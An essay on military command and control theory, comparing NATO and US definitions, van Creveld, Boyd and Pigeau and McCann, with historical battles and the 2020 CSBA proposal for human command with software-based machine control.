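# Command and control in military theory, and the proposal for human command and machine control

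## What command and control mean, and what the machine proposal says

Command and control (C2) is a military commander's exercise of authority and direction over the forces assigned to a mission. This definition closely follows the US Department of Defense's, and NATO has long used nearly the same wording. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), a short guide for the US Congress, defines C2 more plainly as how the department makes operational decisions.

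Military writers usually treat command and control as different in kind. Command is, roughly, the right to decide and the duty to answer for the decision. Control is the work of getting forces to act together so that the decision takes effect. Soldiers and scholars have never agreed on where one ends and the other begins, but this mattered less when people did most of both. In 2020 a study for DARPA, the US defence research agency, proposed that people keep command and software take over much of control. The proposal's meaning depends on how "control" is defined, and the word has at least three military uses.

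### Two units and a bridge

Suppose a colonel has to get a supply column across a river by morning. To take a bridge, she sends an infantry company to drive off the guards and a platoon of engineers to remove any explosives.

Several of the colonel's acts fall under command. She has lawful authority over the two units, which is the core of the definition in US joint doctrine, the manuals shared by the American services. That doctrine, quoted in Air University's *Command and Control Terms of Reference*, also describes command as the art of motivating and directing people. The colonel decides that the bridge matters more than the ford downstream, that she wants it intact, and how many casualties she will risk for it. She tells both units why she wants it, so that they can still act sensibly if the plan breaks down (soldiers call this the commander's intent). If the attack fails, she answers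 for it. The U.S. Marine Corps' basic manual on the subject, *MCDP 6 Command and Control*, states that whoever holds authority must bear matching responsibility.

Other acts fall under control. Someone has to give the units separate roads so that they do not block each other, set the hour of the attack, assign a radio frequency, and draw a line past which the infantry must not fire once the engineers are on the bridge. When the engineers radio that a truck has broken down, someone has to hold the infantry back for twenty minutes. The colonel may do all this herself, though her staff is more likely to. Steve Cornell, a British Army officer, writes in The Strategy Bridge's *Command and Control is Alive and Well* that command creates focus, while control is about convergence, or keeping many moving parts aligned.

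The colonel's decision, her orders, the staff's timetable and the reports coming back together make up C2. The C2 system is the people, radios and procedures that make this possible.

Choosing this infantry company and this platoon over others nearby is hard to classify as command or control. The choice belongs to command if it is part of deciding how much to risk on the bridge, but it looks like control if it depends only on which units are closest and have enough fuel. The classification matters because choosing units is one of the main jobs that the 2020 proposal assigns to software.

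### Three senses of "control"

In legal and organisational documents, control is a grade of authority. It is a limited form of command, and its holder is by definition a commander. If the engineers belong to another commander, who lends them to the colonel until noon, the colonel may tell them where to go and what to do at the bridge, but she may not break up the platoon or replace its lieutenant. NATO's 1988 definition, which Curts and Campbell (2006) reproduce in full in *Rethinking Command & Control*, covers this kind of arrangement. It defines control as a commander's authority over "part of the activities" of subordinate organisations, or of organisations that he does not normally command. American forces recognise several named grades, including operational control and tactical control.

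Control as regulation is an activity. The joint doctrine that Air University quotes uses this meaning when it equates controlling with managing and directing "forces and functions". The roads, the timetable and the no-fire line at the bridge all fall under regulation. Unlike a grade of authority, regulation is something a person can do well or badly, pass to a junior staff officer, or write into a standing procedure that needs no further thought. Machines have done some of it for decades. In a manual first issued in 1996, the U.S. Marine Corps accepted that some command and control happens too fast and too precisely for anything except a computer, and gave the guidance of a missile in flight as its example. It placed devising tactics, operations and strategies at the other extreme, and reserved that work for skilled and experienced people.

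Engineers use "control" more narrowly, to mean feedback. A thermostat with a goal of 20 degrees measures the room, finds it at 17, turns on the heat, and measures again. If *g* is the goal and *x* the measured state, the controller calculates the gap *e* = *g* − *x*, acts to shrink it, and repeats. The theory of this kind of control is called cybernetics, after the book by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. The staff in the bridge example use feedback too. The plan has the military engineers at the near bank by 4.30, a radio report places them 300 metres short, and the staff delay the assault.

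Claverie and Desclaux (2022), in *C2*, interpret all of command and control as a feedback loop. For them, control means measuring how far the present situation is from the desired one and continually adjusting guidance to close the gap. They use the example of a thermostat, in which the commander is the person who sets the dial. The goal therefore comes from outside the loop, and the device works toward it without evaluating it.

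The U.S. Marine Corps drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same engineering. In what its manual calls the traditional view, command and control both run down from the senior officer to the troops. The Marine Corps proposed instead that command runs down and control comes back up, as information that changes what the commander does next. The commander is then part of a system of mutual influence, and no one stands outside it like a chess player over the board. Unlike a thermostat, the commander can use reports to change the plan itself as well as the timetable. For example, the colonel may learn that the enemy has already blown up the bridge, and turn to the ford.

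*Re-Conceptualizing Command and Control*, a 2002 article by the Canadian defence scientists Pigeau and McCann, defines command by human will and control by structures and processes. It treats engineering control as only a subset of military control, which also includes plans, regulations, rules of engagement and military law. That seems right as far as it goes. A staff can use a feedback loop to regulate an attack, but a feedback loop could not have given the colonel the right to borrow another commander's engineers.

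### The circle in the official definitions

NATO's official 1988 glossary defined command and control in terms of each other. Command was the authority vested in an individual for the "direction, coordination, and control of military forces", and control was an authority that a commander exercises, including responsibility for implementing orders. Substituting the second definition into the first makes command, in part, the authority to have authority. Pigeau and McCann called the set of definitions "circular and redundant", and added that the entry for the joint term C2 merely restated the entry for control at greater length.

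Some of this is unavoidable, because dictionaries can only explain words with other words. An experienced officer knows what both terms mean in practice and will not be misled. But part of the trouble is that "control" changes meaning between the two definitions. In NATO's definition of command, it appears next to direction and coordination and most naturally means regulation, while in NATO's definition of control it means a grade of authority.

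American texts had a related problem. The notes to the U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 6* quote an older US dictionary definition in which command includes responsibility for "organizing, directing, coordinating, and controlling military forces". Control was thus part of command, which makes it hard to treat the two as separate. The Marines took a definition of control from the same dictionary that avoided this overlap. It described control as physical or psychological pressure applied so that a person or group will respond as directed, but few officers would think that covers something like the timetable for a bridge.

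NATO has since tried again to define C2. According to *Mapping of C2* (2020), a project of NATO's centre of excellence for command and control (C2COE), members had agreed on only one definition, dated 30 June 2017. It covers commanders' authority, responsibilities and activities in directing and coordinating forces and in implementing orders. It avoids the earlier circularity by leaving out the word "control". However, the definition was in a glossary for communications and information systems and had not been included in doctrine, an omission the centre called "remarkable". The centre cited a NATO doctrine manual's statement that command and control are closely related but not synonymous as an example of the circularity.

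Loose definitions of command and control do limited harm when the same colonel and staff perform both functions, but they matter more when someone proposes assigning one of them to a machine.

### When the phrase appeared

The phrase "command and control" seems to be fairly recent. Pigeau and McCann believe it arrived with information technology in the 1960s. Their evidence came from the military historian Alan English, who had examined an address on higher command in war that the British general William Slim gave to the US Army's staff college in April 1952. Slim spoke at length about command and about headquarters and their organisation, but he never used the word "control". English concluded that before computers, people thought of command as the overarching activity.

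One speech is weak evidence, since Slim may have preferred the older vocabulary. Curts and Campbell cite a Pentagon directive titled "Concept of Operations of the World-Wide Military Command and Control System" and dated 16 October 1962. The phrase "command and control" was therefore in official use by then, though the directive doesn't show who coined it or when.

The system in that title was meant to bring warnings to the president and the secretary of defense and carry their orders to the forces. As Curts and Campbell describe it, the 1960s version was a loose federation of nearly 160 computer systems at 81 locations. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the reconnaissance ship *Liberty* to move further from the coast. Five high-priority messages went out, and none reached the ship for more than 13 hours. By then Israeli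 aircraft and patrol boats had attacked it, apparently by mistake, and killed 34 Americans. The case shows the difference between command and control fairly clearly, because the Joint Chiefs had the authority to move the ship and used it, but the machinery for turning the order into movement failed.

If Pigeau and McCann are right about the history, "control" was added to the phrase "command and control" when computers arrived, so the proposal to let computers do the controlling is less of a break with tradition than it first sounds.

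### The proposal and its authors

*Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020) proposes "human command and machine control". A commander chooses an approach to the operation and enters the tasks through a computer interface, along with an estimate of the enemy's strength. Software finds which units she can currently reach by radio or data link, matches the tasks to those she makes available, and returns one or more candidate plans. Each plan names the units, their tactics and their movements. She approves one, or changes the tasks and runs the software again. Our colonel would type in the bridge, the hour and the risk she will accept. The software would suggest the infantry company and the engineer platoon, possibly alongside a combination that no human staff would have considered. The proposal relies on people for flexibility and creative insight, and on machines for speed and scale.

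The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), an American policy research institute, published the study in February 2020. DARPA sponsored it and two DARPA officials provided guidance, but three CSBA fellows wrote it. Its proposals are their recommendations to the Pentagon, not a DARPA plan or military doctrine.

DARPA contributed the wider concept of mosaic warfare, in which commanders fight with many small, specialised units that they can quickly combine and recombine, like tiles. The agency presented it in August 2017 in *Strategic Technology Office Outlines Vision for "Mosaic Warfare"*. Magnuson (2018), in *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare*, credits the term to Tom Burns, then director of the Strategic Technology Office, and Dan Patt, his former deputy director. Patt was later second author on the CSBA study. By then he had left DARPA, was running a commercial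 robotics and AI company, and held a non-resident fellowship at CSBA.

DARPA paid for the study, which examines the agency's own concept, but did not write it. One of the researchers had helped to name the concept. Such ties are common in defence research and do not make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to look closely at the evidence, much of which comes from wargames that CSBA designed and ran itself.

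The study's section "Human Command and Machine Control" describes a procedure at some length but does not define "command" or "control", so it is unclear which sense of "control" the proposal gives to the machine. The obvious reading is regulation, since the software works out who goes where and when, but the plans it returns also include tactics, which the Marine Corps had reserved for experienced people. "Control" could also mean feedback, because units report their results and the commander can adjust the tasks and run the software again. Clark and colleagues would also have the software break a large force into cells, each under its own commander, when communications are poor. Deciding which commander gets which forces comes close to distributing authority.

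## How commanders have coped with uncertainty

The software that CSBA proposed would gather reports and work through options much faster than a human staff. Commanders have long wanted something like it. In *Command in War* (1985), the Israeli military historian Martin van Creveld studied command from antiquity to the Vietnam War and found that railways, the telegraph, radio and helicopters each brought new possibilities and new limitations. Throughout, commanders sought certainty about the enemy and their own forces. Wavell Room (2023), a British military website, quotes his summary of the whole history as "an endless quest for certainty".

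Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, point out that van Creveld used "command" to cover both command and control, much as people use "management" for everything involved in running a business.

### Two remedies for knowing too little

*Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of the Marine Corps manual, opens with a passage from van Creveld on organisations that lack the information their task requires. He wrote that such an organisation can either process more information or rearrange itself and the task so that it needs less. He thought no third way was conceivable, and that an organisation that did neither would perform worse.

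A colonel who wants to capture a bridge but does not know how many guards are on it can send scouts, ask for aerial photographs and assign more people to analyze the results. Or she can give the infantry captain mortars, a reserve platoon and permission to change the plan, so that the attack can succeed whether there are ten guards or sixty. Van Creveld preferred the second course. *Command Concepts* (Builder, Bankes and Nordin, 1999), a study for the American research institute RAND, describes his version of it as dividing the task into parts and creating forces able to deal with each part more or less independently.

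He distrusted the first remedy, gathering more information, because it tends to make the problem worse. More information needs more channels to carry it and a bigger headquarters to read it. A bigger headquarters has more specialists, who must coordinate with one another and who each want reports on their own subject, so units in the field spend more time reporting. By the time the staff have digested the reports, some of the information is out of date, and they ask for more.

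### Napoleon, the Somme and Vietnam

In October 1806 Napoleon led about 180,000 men into Saxony to find and beat the Prussian army, and his orders could travel no faster than a horse. His chief of staff, Berthier, ran the regular traffic of reports and instructions. Napoleon also sent his own officers to find out whatever he most wanted to know, which let him check what his subordinates had chosen to write. Van Creveld called this a "directed telescope". The army marched in corps, each with its own infantry, cavalry and guns, and able to hold off a larger enemy until neighbouring corps arrived.

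On 14 October Napoleon attacked what he took to be the main Prussian army at Jena. The main army was some 20 kilometres to the north, at Auerstedt, where Marshal Davout's single corps of about 27,000 men beat more than twice its number. Napoleon learned of that battle in the evening and at first did not believe it. Another French corps, under Marshal Bernadotte, missed both battles. Judged by how much Napoleon knew, he commanded poorly that day, yet his forces destroyed the Prussian army as a fighting force. They succeeded because the corps could survive his mistakes, and Davout's leadership of one of them helped.

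The British generals who planned the attack on the Somme in 1916 had telephones and plenty of time to prepare, and they tried to fix the course of the battle in advance. Their artillery shelled the German trenches for a week, and the infantry advanced at 7.30 in the morning on 1 July. The guns then shifted to more distant targets at fixed times, even where machine guns had stopped the infantry. Telephone lines ran back from the British front trench, but beyond it the attackers depended mostly on runners, flags and pigeons. At the southern end, where the attack went well, the troops took Montauban and then halted, as the plan required. The British suffered more than 57,000 casualties that day, including over 19,000 dead.

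The Somme complicates van Creveld's pair of remedies because a timetable also lets an army operate with less information, since everyone knows in advance what to do and when. But Napoleon's arrangement gave subordinates more freedom to depart from the plan than the British one did. Davout had the authority and the troops to fight a battle that nobody had foreseen, while a British battalion commander could not even call back the artillery barrage.

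In Vietnam, radios and helicopters gave American commanders the contact with their troops that British commanders had lacked beyond their own front trench. Pigeau and McCann quote van Creveld's description of a company commander in a firefight, with his battalion commander circling overhead, the brigade commander about a thousand feet above that, and the division commander in a still higher helicopter. Each could watch the one below and call the company commander to ask what was going on. Because the equipment worked, the officer with the least time to spare had the most questions to answer.

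A helicopter can also serve as a directed telescope. US Air Force colonel John Boyd's briefing *Organic Design for Command and Control* (last known printed version 1987) includes an Israeli example from van Creveld. During the war of June 1967, General Yeshayahu Gavish flew from unit to unit, listened in on his subordinates' radio networks, and had staff officers in half-tracks follow two of his divisions and report to him. Once he overheard enough to correct an "entirely false" picture of the battle that was forming at a subordinate headquarters. Gavish had much the same means as the Americans in Vietnam. The difference seems to lie in how often a senior officer interrupts, which better equipment does not determine.

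### The commander's idea of the battle

Builder and colleagues admired van Creveld's book but thought he had stopped short of saying what command and control is. Their answer starts with the command concept, a vision of a coming operation that informs the commander's decisions during it. A good concept covers what the enemy is trying to do, what one's own forces should do about it, which signs would show that the concept is wrong, and what to do if it is. It resembles the commander's intent but is much fuller.

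This gives the C2 system a limited job. Before the battle, it supplies what the commander needs to form the concept and conveys the concept to subordinates. During the battle, it should above all report when the concept is failing. In the extreme case, Builder and colleagues argue, a commander whose concept was perfect and perfectly understood could leave before the fighting started. They take heavy message traffic during the battle as a sign that the concept was faulty or that subordinates had not understood it. They reject models of C2 based on feedback alone, in which the commander waits for signals and reacts, because these models leave out anticipation.

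Their best example is the Battle of Midway in June 1942. American codebreakers in Hawaii could read fragments of Japanese naval messages, which pointed to an attack on a place called "AF". To test whether AF was Midway Island, the Midway garrison radioed in plain English that its fresh-water machinery had broken down. Two days later the Americans intercepted a Japanese report that AF was low on fresh water. Admiral Chester Nimitz, the American commander in the Pacific, then wrote a plan, and his headquarters made 86 copies of it. The plan set out the expected Japanese forces, routes and timing. Nimitz would place his three aircraft carriers north-east of the island, on the flank of the Japanese carriers, and strike those first.

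Once the American carriers sailed, Nimitz could broadcast to them, but they could not reply without giving away their position. On 3 June a patrol aircraft reported the Japanese "main body" west of Midway. Nimitz sent a correction saying that this was only the landing force and that the Japanese carriers would come from the north-west the next morning. They did, and American aircraft sank all four for the loss of one American carrier. Builder and colleagues consider even Nimitz's correction unnecessary, because the admirals at sea already knew the plan well enough to disregard the report.

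Midway fits the theory closely, but Nimitz's idea was so good because of exceptional information gathering, which was van Creveld's first remedy for uncertainty. Builder and colleagues accept that information used to form a concept matters at least as much as information used to check it. They also concede that the system would have failed Nimitz if he had been badly wrong. Luck also helped. Only six of the 41 torpedo bombers from the American carriers came back, and none of the 41 scored a hit. The dive-bombers had trouble finding the enemy, but happened to arrive when the Japanese fighters were flying low and the Japanese carriers were preparing aircraft for another strike.

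The method also has a weakness, because Builder and colleagues reconstructed an "ideal" concept for each of six battles from histories written afterwards, with hindsight about what the commander should have said. Their verdicts are not entirely consistent. In the summary they count General Heinz Guderian, who broke through the French at Sedan in 1940, among commanders without a clearly expressed concept, but in a later chapter they list the Sedan concept among the fully articulated ones.

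Van Creveld attributes the crowded radio networks of Vietnam to powerful communications and close supervision, but Builder and colleagues offer a different explanation. In November 1965 Lieutenant Colonel Harold Moore landed his battalion in the Ia Drang valley expecting a weak enemy in flight, and met a strong one that attacked. Messages filled the command networks, nearly all of them about keeping control of the situation. Builder and colleagues attribute this traffic to the collapse of Moore's concept, which forced him to invent new ones under fire. Both explanations could be true of the same war, but they call for different remedies, since restraining senior officers would not have corrected Moore's idea of the enemy.

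### Boyd's objection to the phrase

Boyd thought the words "command and control" were part of the trouble. He had in mind the chaotic evacuation of Saigon in 1975, the failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980, and two large exercises that had gone badly. He complained that the institutional response each time was to add more sensors, computers, displays and satellites, tied into one giant system.

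Boyd described what a commander does as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (OODA), and he equated this loop with command and control. The colonel sees smoke near the bridge (observe). She takes it to mean that the guards are burning their stores before they leave (orient), chooses to attack an hour early (decide) and sends the infantry forward (act). The result gives her something new to observe. Boyd held that orientation matters most, because it shapes the other three steps. It draws on culture, upbringing and past experience, so another officer might have read the same smoke as a trap. A force that goes through the loop faster than its enemy can leave the enemy reacting to a situation that no longer exists.

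On this view, speed comes largely from needing fewer messages. Officers who have faced the same varied situations together can communicate less because they form similar pictures of events and trust one another. Mission command, which grew out of Prussian practice, rests on a similar idea. When a system turns people's attention to its own procedures, they lose touch with the enemy and the terrain.

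Boyd first tried to keep the terms "command" and "control" by redefining them. Command would give clear direction, and control would only assess what was happening, invisibly and without interfering. The Marine Corps later described control similarly, as information coming back up the chain of command. But Boyd noticed that "control" ordinarily means regulating and restraining, and traced it to a medieval Latin word for a duplicate roll used as a check. He replaced the pair with "leadership" and "monitoring", then decided that "monitoring" was inadequate. He finally chose "appreciation and leadership", where appreciation means perceiving clearly what is happening and recognising what is of value in it.

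The briefing is weak evidence. Boyd gives the Somme and Napoleon's staff officers one line each, and his appeals to Gödel's proof and the second law of thermodynamics are analogies at best. He also doesn't provide independent support for van Creveld, because *Auftragstaktik for Whole Foods*, a post on the website of Boyd's editor Chet Richards, names van Creveld as a significant influence on him. Boyd's vocabulary also has no place for regulation, such as the scheduling of road traffic, which trust and a shared outlook do not provide. In September 1944, for example, when British and American forces tried to reach the Rhine bridge at Arnhem, a British corps had to move 20,000 vehicles up a single road in 60 hours.

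### When information processing becomes cheap

Van Creveld's argument implies that as information becomes easier to process, commanders will demand more of it and decisions will move up the chain of command, unless someone also reorganises the force. Simonetti and Tripodi expect a similar result from networks that show every level of command the same picture. They worry that senior leaders will direct small units themselves, bypassing their staffs and the commanders in between. But part of van Creveld's reasoning assumes that people read the reports. Software that digests reports without a larger headquarters would remove one source of the growing demand for information. It would not restrain a general watching the battle from a helicopter, who could now ask as many questions as he liked.

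The proposal from Clark and colleagues combines the two remedies. Its planning software increases processing capacity, and dividing the force into cells under their own commanders reduces how much each commander has to know. Van Creveld's theory supports this division of command but gives reason to doubt that it would remain intact once the software was in use.

Builder and colleagues expect steeply diminishing returns from extra information during a battle. Cheap information processing should help more beforehand, when a commander is forming an idea and looking for what might prove it wrong. Arnhem illustrates this. The planners dismissed warnings of German strength, and two weakened armoured divisions turned out to be near the bridge. Radios failed, so the army commander did not learn how desperate the British division's position was until the fifth day, and aircraft kept dropping supplies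 on ground the Germans held. One working channel carrying the right message would have helped more than many routine reports. Builder and colleagues accept, however, that a commander whose concept has failed may need a great deal of technology to build another one quickly.

For Boyd, easier information processing is an advantage only if it improves orientation. Simonetti and Tripodi expect automation to speed up observing, orienting and acting, and want a human to keep making the decisions. That division seems harder to maintain if Boyd is right that orientation shapes how people decide. A colonel who chooses among plans prepared by software still makes the choice, but the software has already determined which plans she sees.

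## Command as human will, control as structures and processes

Boyd gave up the word "control" because it suggested restraint, but Pigeau and McCann kept both the word and that meaning, and treated overcoming the restraint as part of command. Their work began in 1993, when a Canadian defence laboratory asked them to set up a research programme on command and control. They spent a year reading, interviewing commanders from all the services and attending meetings about new C2 systems. They found so little agreement on what the terms meant that they decided to start from scratch.

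Their 2002 article assumes that "only humans command" and bases two definitions on this. Command is "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission". Control is "those structures and processes devised by command to enable it and to manage risk". The definition of control refers to command but not the reverse, which avoids the circularity in NATO's old glossary. But unlike NATO's definition of command, theirs does not require a commander to hold any authority.

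### Why the chain of command counts as control

For Pigeau and McCann, a structure is a framework that sorts things and relates them to each other, such as an army's list of its units or a database of terrain. A process is a regulated procedure for using structures. Written plans are processes, and so are rules of engagement, which set out when soldiers may use force. Control also includes weapons, doctrine and training programmes.

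On this view, the chain of command is also part of control, not command. People invented it, and it sorts officers into posts and fixes what each may decide. A commander's post gives its holder the resources and permission to be inventive, but also limits that permission. Armies also channel command through tradition, professional ethics and self-discipline.

Control reduces uncertainty by shrinking the problem. A colonel who has to get a supply column across a river has many options, but most of them drop out once she treats the task as an attack on a defended bridge, for which her army has a drill. Her staff then know which questions to ask, and each unit can roughly predict what the others will do. This makes the army less flexible, because the discarded options may have included the best one, such as hiring a local ferryman.

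Every control system also contains assumptions about the situations in which it will be used. Day's *The Right Tool for the Job*, a 2007 Canadian staff-college thesis, gives the example of a military radio, whose designers have to assume how wet and dirty it will get, whether an enemy will jam it, and even how big the users' hands are. Pigeau and McCann argue that more complex systems contain more of these assumptions. They rank equipment and software as the most rigid kind of control, followed by plans and rules of engagement, and then by organisation and doctrine, which are somewhat looser. That ranking fits software with fixed rules better than software that can write a new plan.

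Armies can have too much control, as with the helicopters stacked above a company commander in Vietnam. Day summarises the explanations for this from earlier papers by Pigeau and McCann. Armies had decades during the Cold War to elaborate their procedures, and following a procedure makes people feel that they are acting. Control is also easier to measure than command. Staff can report that they followed the procedure, and this then seems to prove that the procedure was worth having.

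### Commanding and controlling as acts

Pigeau and McCann assign much to control but reserve creativity and will for command. They mean everyday creativity, like that of a soldier who talks his way through a checkpoint or a driver who finds another road home. They define will as "diligent purposefulness", which needs both motivation and opportunity. They illustrate motivation with the work-to-rule, a protest in which employees do only what their written duties require. Production slows because the rules do not cover the many small problems that willing workers solve unasked.

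A table in the article lists the acts that fall under each definition. A person commands by creating new structures and processes, starting and stopping them, setting the conditions for starting and stopping them, or modifying them when the situation demands it. A person controls by monitoring structures and processes that are already running, carrying out set procedures, or adjusting them as an existing plan provides.

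Both lists include making changes, so the distinction depends on whether somebody provided for the change in advance. Suppose the plan for the bridge allows the staff to delay the assault by up to half an hour if the engineers are late. An officer who then holds the infantry back for twenty minutes is controlling. If the plan doesn't cover a delay and he thinks of sending the infantry over in boats, he is commanding, whatever his rank. This test moves some work usually classed as control into command. An officer who devises a new no-fire line is commanding, although drawing the line looks like regulation, and those who enforce it are controlling.

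Planning is divided in the same way. A formal planning procedure belongs to control, but a note in the article lists points where it needs human creativity: starting the process, thinking up possible courses of action, and choosing the criteria for judging them. CSBA's proposal would have software think up the courses of action.

Most acts combine command and control. In Pigeau and McCann's example, a soldier with a rifle commands when she decides to pull the trigger, because she judges whether the shot is safe and whether she will accept responsibility for hitting or missing. If she keeps firing at the same target, watching where the rounds land and correcting her aim, she is controlling. If someone else tells her exactly when to shoot and when to stop, that person commands and she controls.

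An officer can give an order without commanding. A platoon commander who passes a company commander's order to a sergeant word for word has created nothing, so Pigeau and McCann count the act as control. He would be commanding if he interpreted the order and altered it to suit the situation. A fighter pilot alone in the cockpit can command even with nobody to give orders to.

The relayed order shows a weakness in the scheme. One platoon commander may think hard about an order and conclude that it needs no change, while another repeats it without thinking. The sergeant hears the same words from both, and the rule classes both officers as controlling, although the first has exercised judgement. The rule also does not track blame, because an officer who passes on a plainly unlawful order is not excused by having changed nothing.

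Pigeau and McCann think their most controversial conclusion is that anyone in a military, even the newest recruit, can command. In a note, they describe the attacks of 11 September 2001, which they condemn, as "perfect examples" of the creative expression of human will. Command in their sense therefore requires neither rank nor lawful purpose. This creates a practical problem for armies, which want inventive people but cannot have everyone inventing at once.

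### Competency, authority and responsibility

Their answer is a model of how much command a given person should have. It rates people on three dimensions.

Competency covers physical and intellectual skill, emotional toughness, and the ability to deal with other people. Authority is partly legal, granted by governments and superiors, and partly personal, earned from peers and subordinates through reputation and example. Guerrilla leaders may have only personal authority. Responsibility also has two parts. Extrinsic responsibility is a person's willingness to answer to others for the power they hold. A superior can write down what a subordinate is accountable for, but extrinsic responsibility exists only once the subordinate accepts it. Intrinsic responsibility is the obligation people feel toward the mission without anyone imposing it, and Pigeau and McCann consider it the most fundamental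 part of the model.

At any fixed level of competency, authority and responsibility can combine in four ways.

| | Much responsibility accepted | Little responsibility accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Much authority | Balanced (maximal) command | Dangerous command |
| Little authority | Ineffectual command | Minimal command |

Minimal command is also balanced, since the person has little power and little to answer for. The example of ineffectual command is Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who led the United Nations force in Rwanda during the 1994 genocide. He felt intensely responsible for the mission but had too few troops and too narrow a mandate to stop the killing. For dangerous command, Pigeau and McCann cite abuses such as the 1968 My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers murdered hundreds of Vietnamese villagers.

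A person's competency should determine how much authority and responsibility they have. A recruit should have little of either, and a general a great deal of both. If the three qualities are plotted on three axes, the good combinations form a thick diagonal band from low on all three to high on all three, which Pigeau and McCann call the balanced command envelope. Armies should keep their people inside it, though a short period just outside may help, as when an officer grows into an acting post. Skilled people with too little authority tend to become bored.

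The envelope is a hypothesis, and Pigeau and McCann say that the exact relationship between the three dimensions is an empirical question. The article provides no scales for measuring any of them, so an army can use the model to ask whether a post is out of balance but not to calculate by how much.

According to Day, the model implies a limit on how much better equipment can improve command. Control can directly support only four of the model's eight components: physical and intellectual competency, legal authority and extrinsic responsibility. A longer-range sensor lets a commander see farther, but no procedure can supply the trust of the troops or a sense of duty. A system that helps with one component may also harm another. If the best displays are at a rear headquarters, for example, commanders may stay there and lose personal authority with the soldiers at the front.

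### Giving authority to a machine

In one paragraph, Pigeau and McCann apply the model to automated systems that a military might allow to attack or defend faster than any person could. Such a system would have authority but could not accept responsibility, which they call dangerous command. The human commander would still have to answer for what the system did, but with less authority than before, and might end up in ineffectual command.

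The Canadian Army's *Command* (2018), an overview manual, reprints a passage on delegation from the public inquiry into the conduct of Canadian troops in Somalia. According to the passage, superiors who delegate authority remain responsible for the subordinate's acts, for choosing that subordinate, and for the decision to delegate. So when a colonel delegates to a captain, the colonel keeps her own responsibility and the captain takes on some as well, whereas delegating to a machine adds no one who can answer for the result.

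Pigeau and McCann deduce the warning from their model and offer no data on automated systems to support it. The warning also fits awkwardly with their premise that only humans command, since a machine should then have no place in a chart of command capability, even in the dangerous corner. The argument works better if the chart describes the whole arrangement of people and machines.

A harder problem is that their own table of acts can conflict with the warning. Suppose the captain of a warship switches on a gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles. He has set the conditions under which it may fire, and he can turn it off. According to the table, he commanded when he set those conditions and switched the gun on, and the gun is only carrying out a set procedure, but according to the warning he has handed authority to a machine.

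Pigeau and McCann give no rule for choosing between these descriptions. The choice probably depends largely on what the captain could foresee. He has given up little if the gun does only what he expected when he set it, but if it selects targets in ways he could not have predicted, he will have to answer for decisions he had almost no part in.

### Is "only humans command" a finding?

Pigeau and McCann call their premise an assumption and an axiom, and consider it self-evident. O'Reilly's staff-college paper, *The Future of Command and Control in the Canadian Forces*, quotes an earlier text in which they call it a "pivotal axiom" that all technology and doctrine must support. They also include the word "human" in their definition of command. No discovery could therefore refute the premise within their framework. Even if a machine planned better than every living general, their definition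 would exclude what it did from command.

However, they give three reasons for the choice, each of which needs to be tested separately. They write that only humans think flexibly enough to solve complicated and unexpected problems, that only humans accept responsibility for success or failure, and that only humans have the drive to turn satisfactory performance into something outstanding.

Creativity is the easiest to test, and the claim that it requires a human looks weaker now. Pigeau and McCann cite a psychologist's definition of a creative process as one that is original, suits the problem and reaches completion. Software can meet this definition, and by 2026 it can produce original, workable solutions to new problems. A defender of the premise can reply that war is harder than most such problems, because the enemy adapts and the reports are often wrong. *Automating the OODA Loop in the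 Age of AI* argues that AI cannot reliably or safely supplement human judgement of the strategic environment, let alone replace it. But that is a claim about performance, so people would have to retest it with each generation of software.

According to War Room (2025), an online journal of the US Army War College, American defence policies that keep a "human in the loop" also rest on a belief in the power of human intuition. Policies based on that belief become harder to defend as machines improve.

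Responsibility gives the premise firmer support, because it does not depend on how clever the machine is. A court martial cannot usefully try a computer program, which has no career or liberty to lose. Under the model, however, accepting responsibility is not a condition of commanding. An officer who has great power but refuses to answer for it is still in command, though dangerously so. Responsibility therefore supports a rule about whom an army should allow to command, but it does not show that a machine would be unable to create, start, stop and modify plans.

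Motivation is the most ambiguous of the three. If it matters because motivated people deal with problems their instructions left out, an army could test a system for it by checking whether the system pursues the purpose of an order or only its wording. Persistence alone would be weak evidence of motivation, since machines do not get tired or lose heart. But Pigeau and McCann also connect motivation with honour, loyalty and duty. If an act is command only when it comes from those feelings, performance on the battlefield could not show whether a machine has them.

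The premise is therefore a stipulation, and its best justification is that someone should be answerable for the use of force. This is a good reason to keep people in command, but it is separate from the claim that machines cannot command.

### What Canadian forces did with the idea

By 2002 the framework was the basis of a Canadian defence research programme on command, and a research group from Canada, Britain, the United States and Australia was using it to structure discussions. In the introduction to *The Operational Art*, a Canadian Defence Academy book, the military historian Allan English (2006) called Pigeau and McCann two of Canada's leading theoreticians of command. They were more modest, and Day quotes them as offering "only a new framework, not a theory".

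Their 2002 article leaves the joint term C2 for later. In other work they define it as establishing common intent to achieve coordinated action. Day explains that this intent has an explicit part, which commanders put into orders, and a much larger implicit part, the expectations people absorb from their training, service and society. A force can rely mostly on explicit instructions for familiar problems, but chaotic problems require more shared expectations, which take far longer to build.

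Day wanted the Canadian Forces to base all their C2 doctrine on the framework, and surveyed how far they had already adopted it. The army had used the concepts of explicit and implicit intent in a manual as early as 1996. The air force had printed Pigeau and McCann's definitions of command and control beside the official ones without connecting them. Joint doctrine, which covers all the services, left out the framework and kept NATO's circular wording.

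Day also applied the framework to Canada Command, a headquarters created in 2006 to run military operations at home. Its regional commanders had to respond to events such as forest fires and earthquakes, but except in certain emergencies they had few forces until their superiors assigned more. Day therefore concluded that some responses might be ineffective. His conclusion is sensible, but an experienced officer might have reached it without the framework.

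O'Reilly adopted Pigeau and McCann's definitions because they do not tie command to authority or control to technology, and argued that Canada should replace its military hierarchy with a flatter, more agile organisation. Pigeau and McCann did not go that far. But their scheme makes his argument easier, because if the chain of command is only a control structure, people can redesign it and still have command.

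Later manuals used less of the framework. The Royal Canadian Air Force (2017) replaced its C2 manual with one that uses NATO's wording to define both command and control as forms of authority. A trace of the framework may remain in a table that describes command as focused on "establishing common intent".

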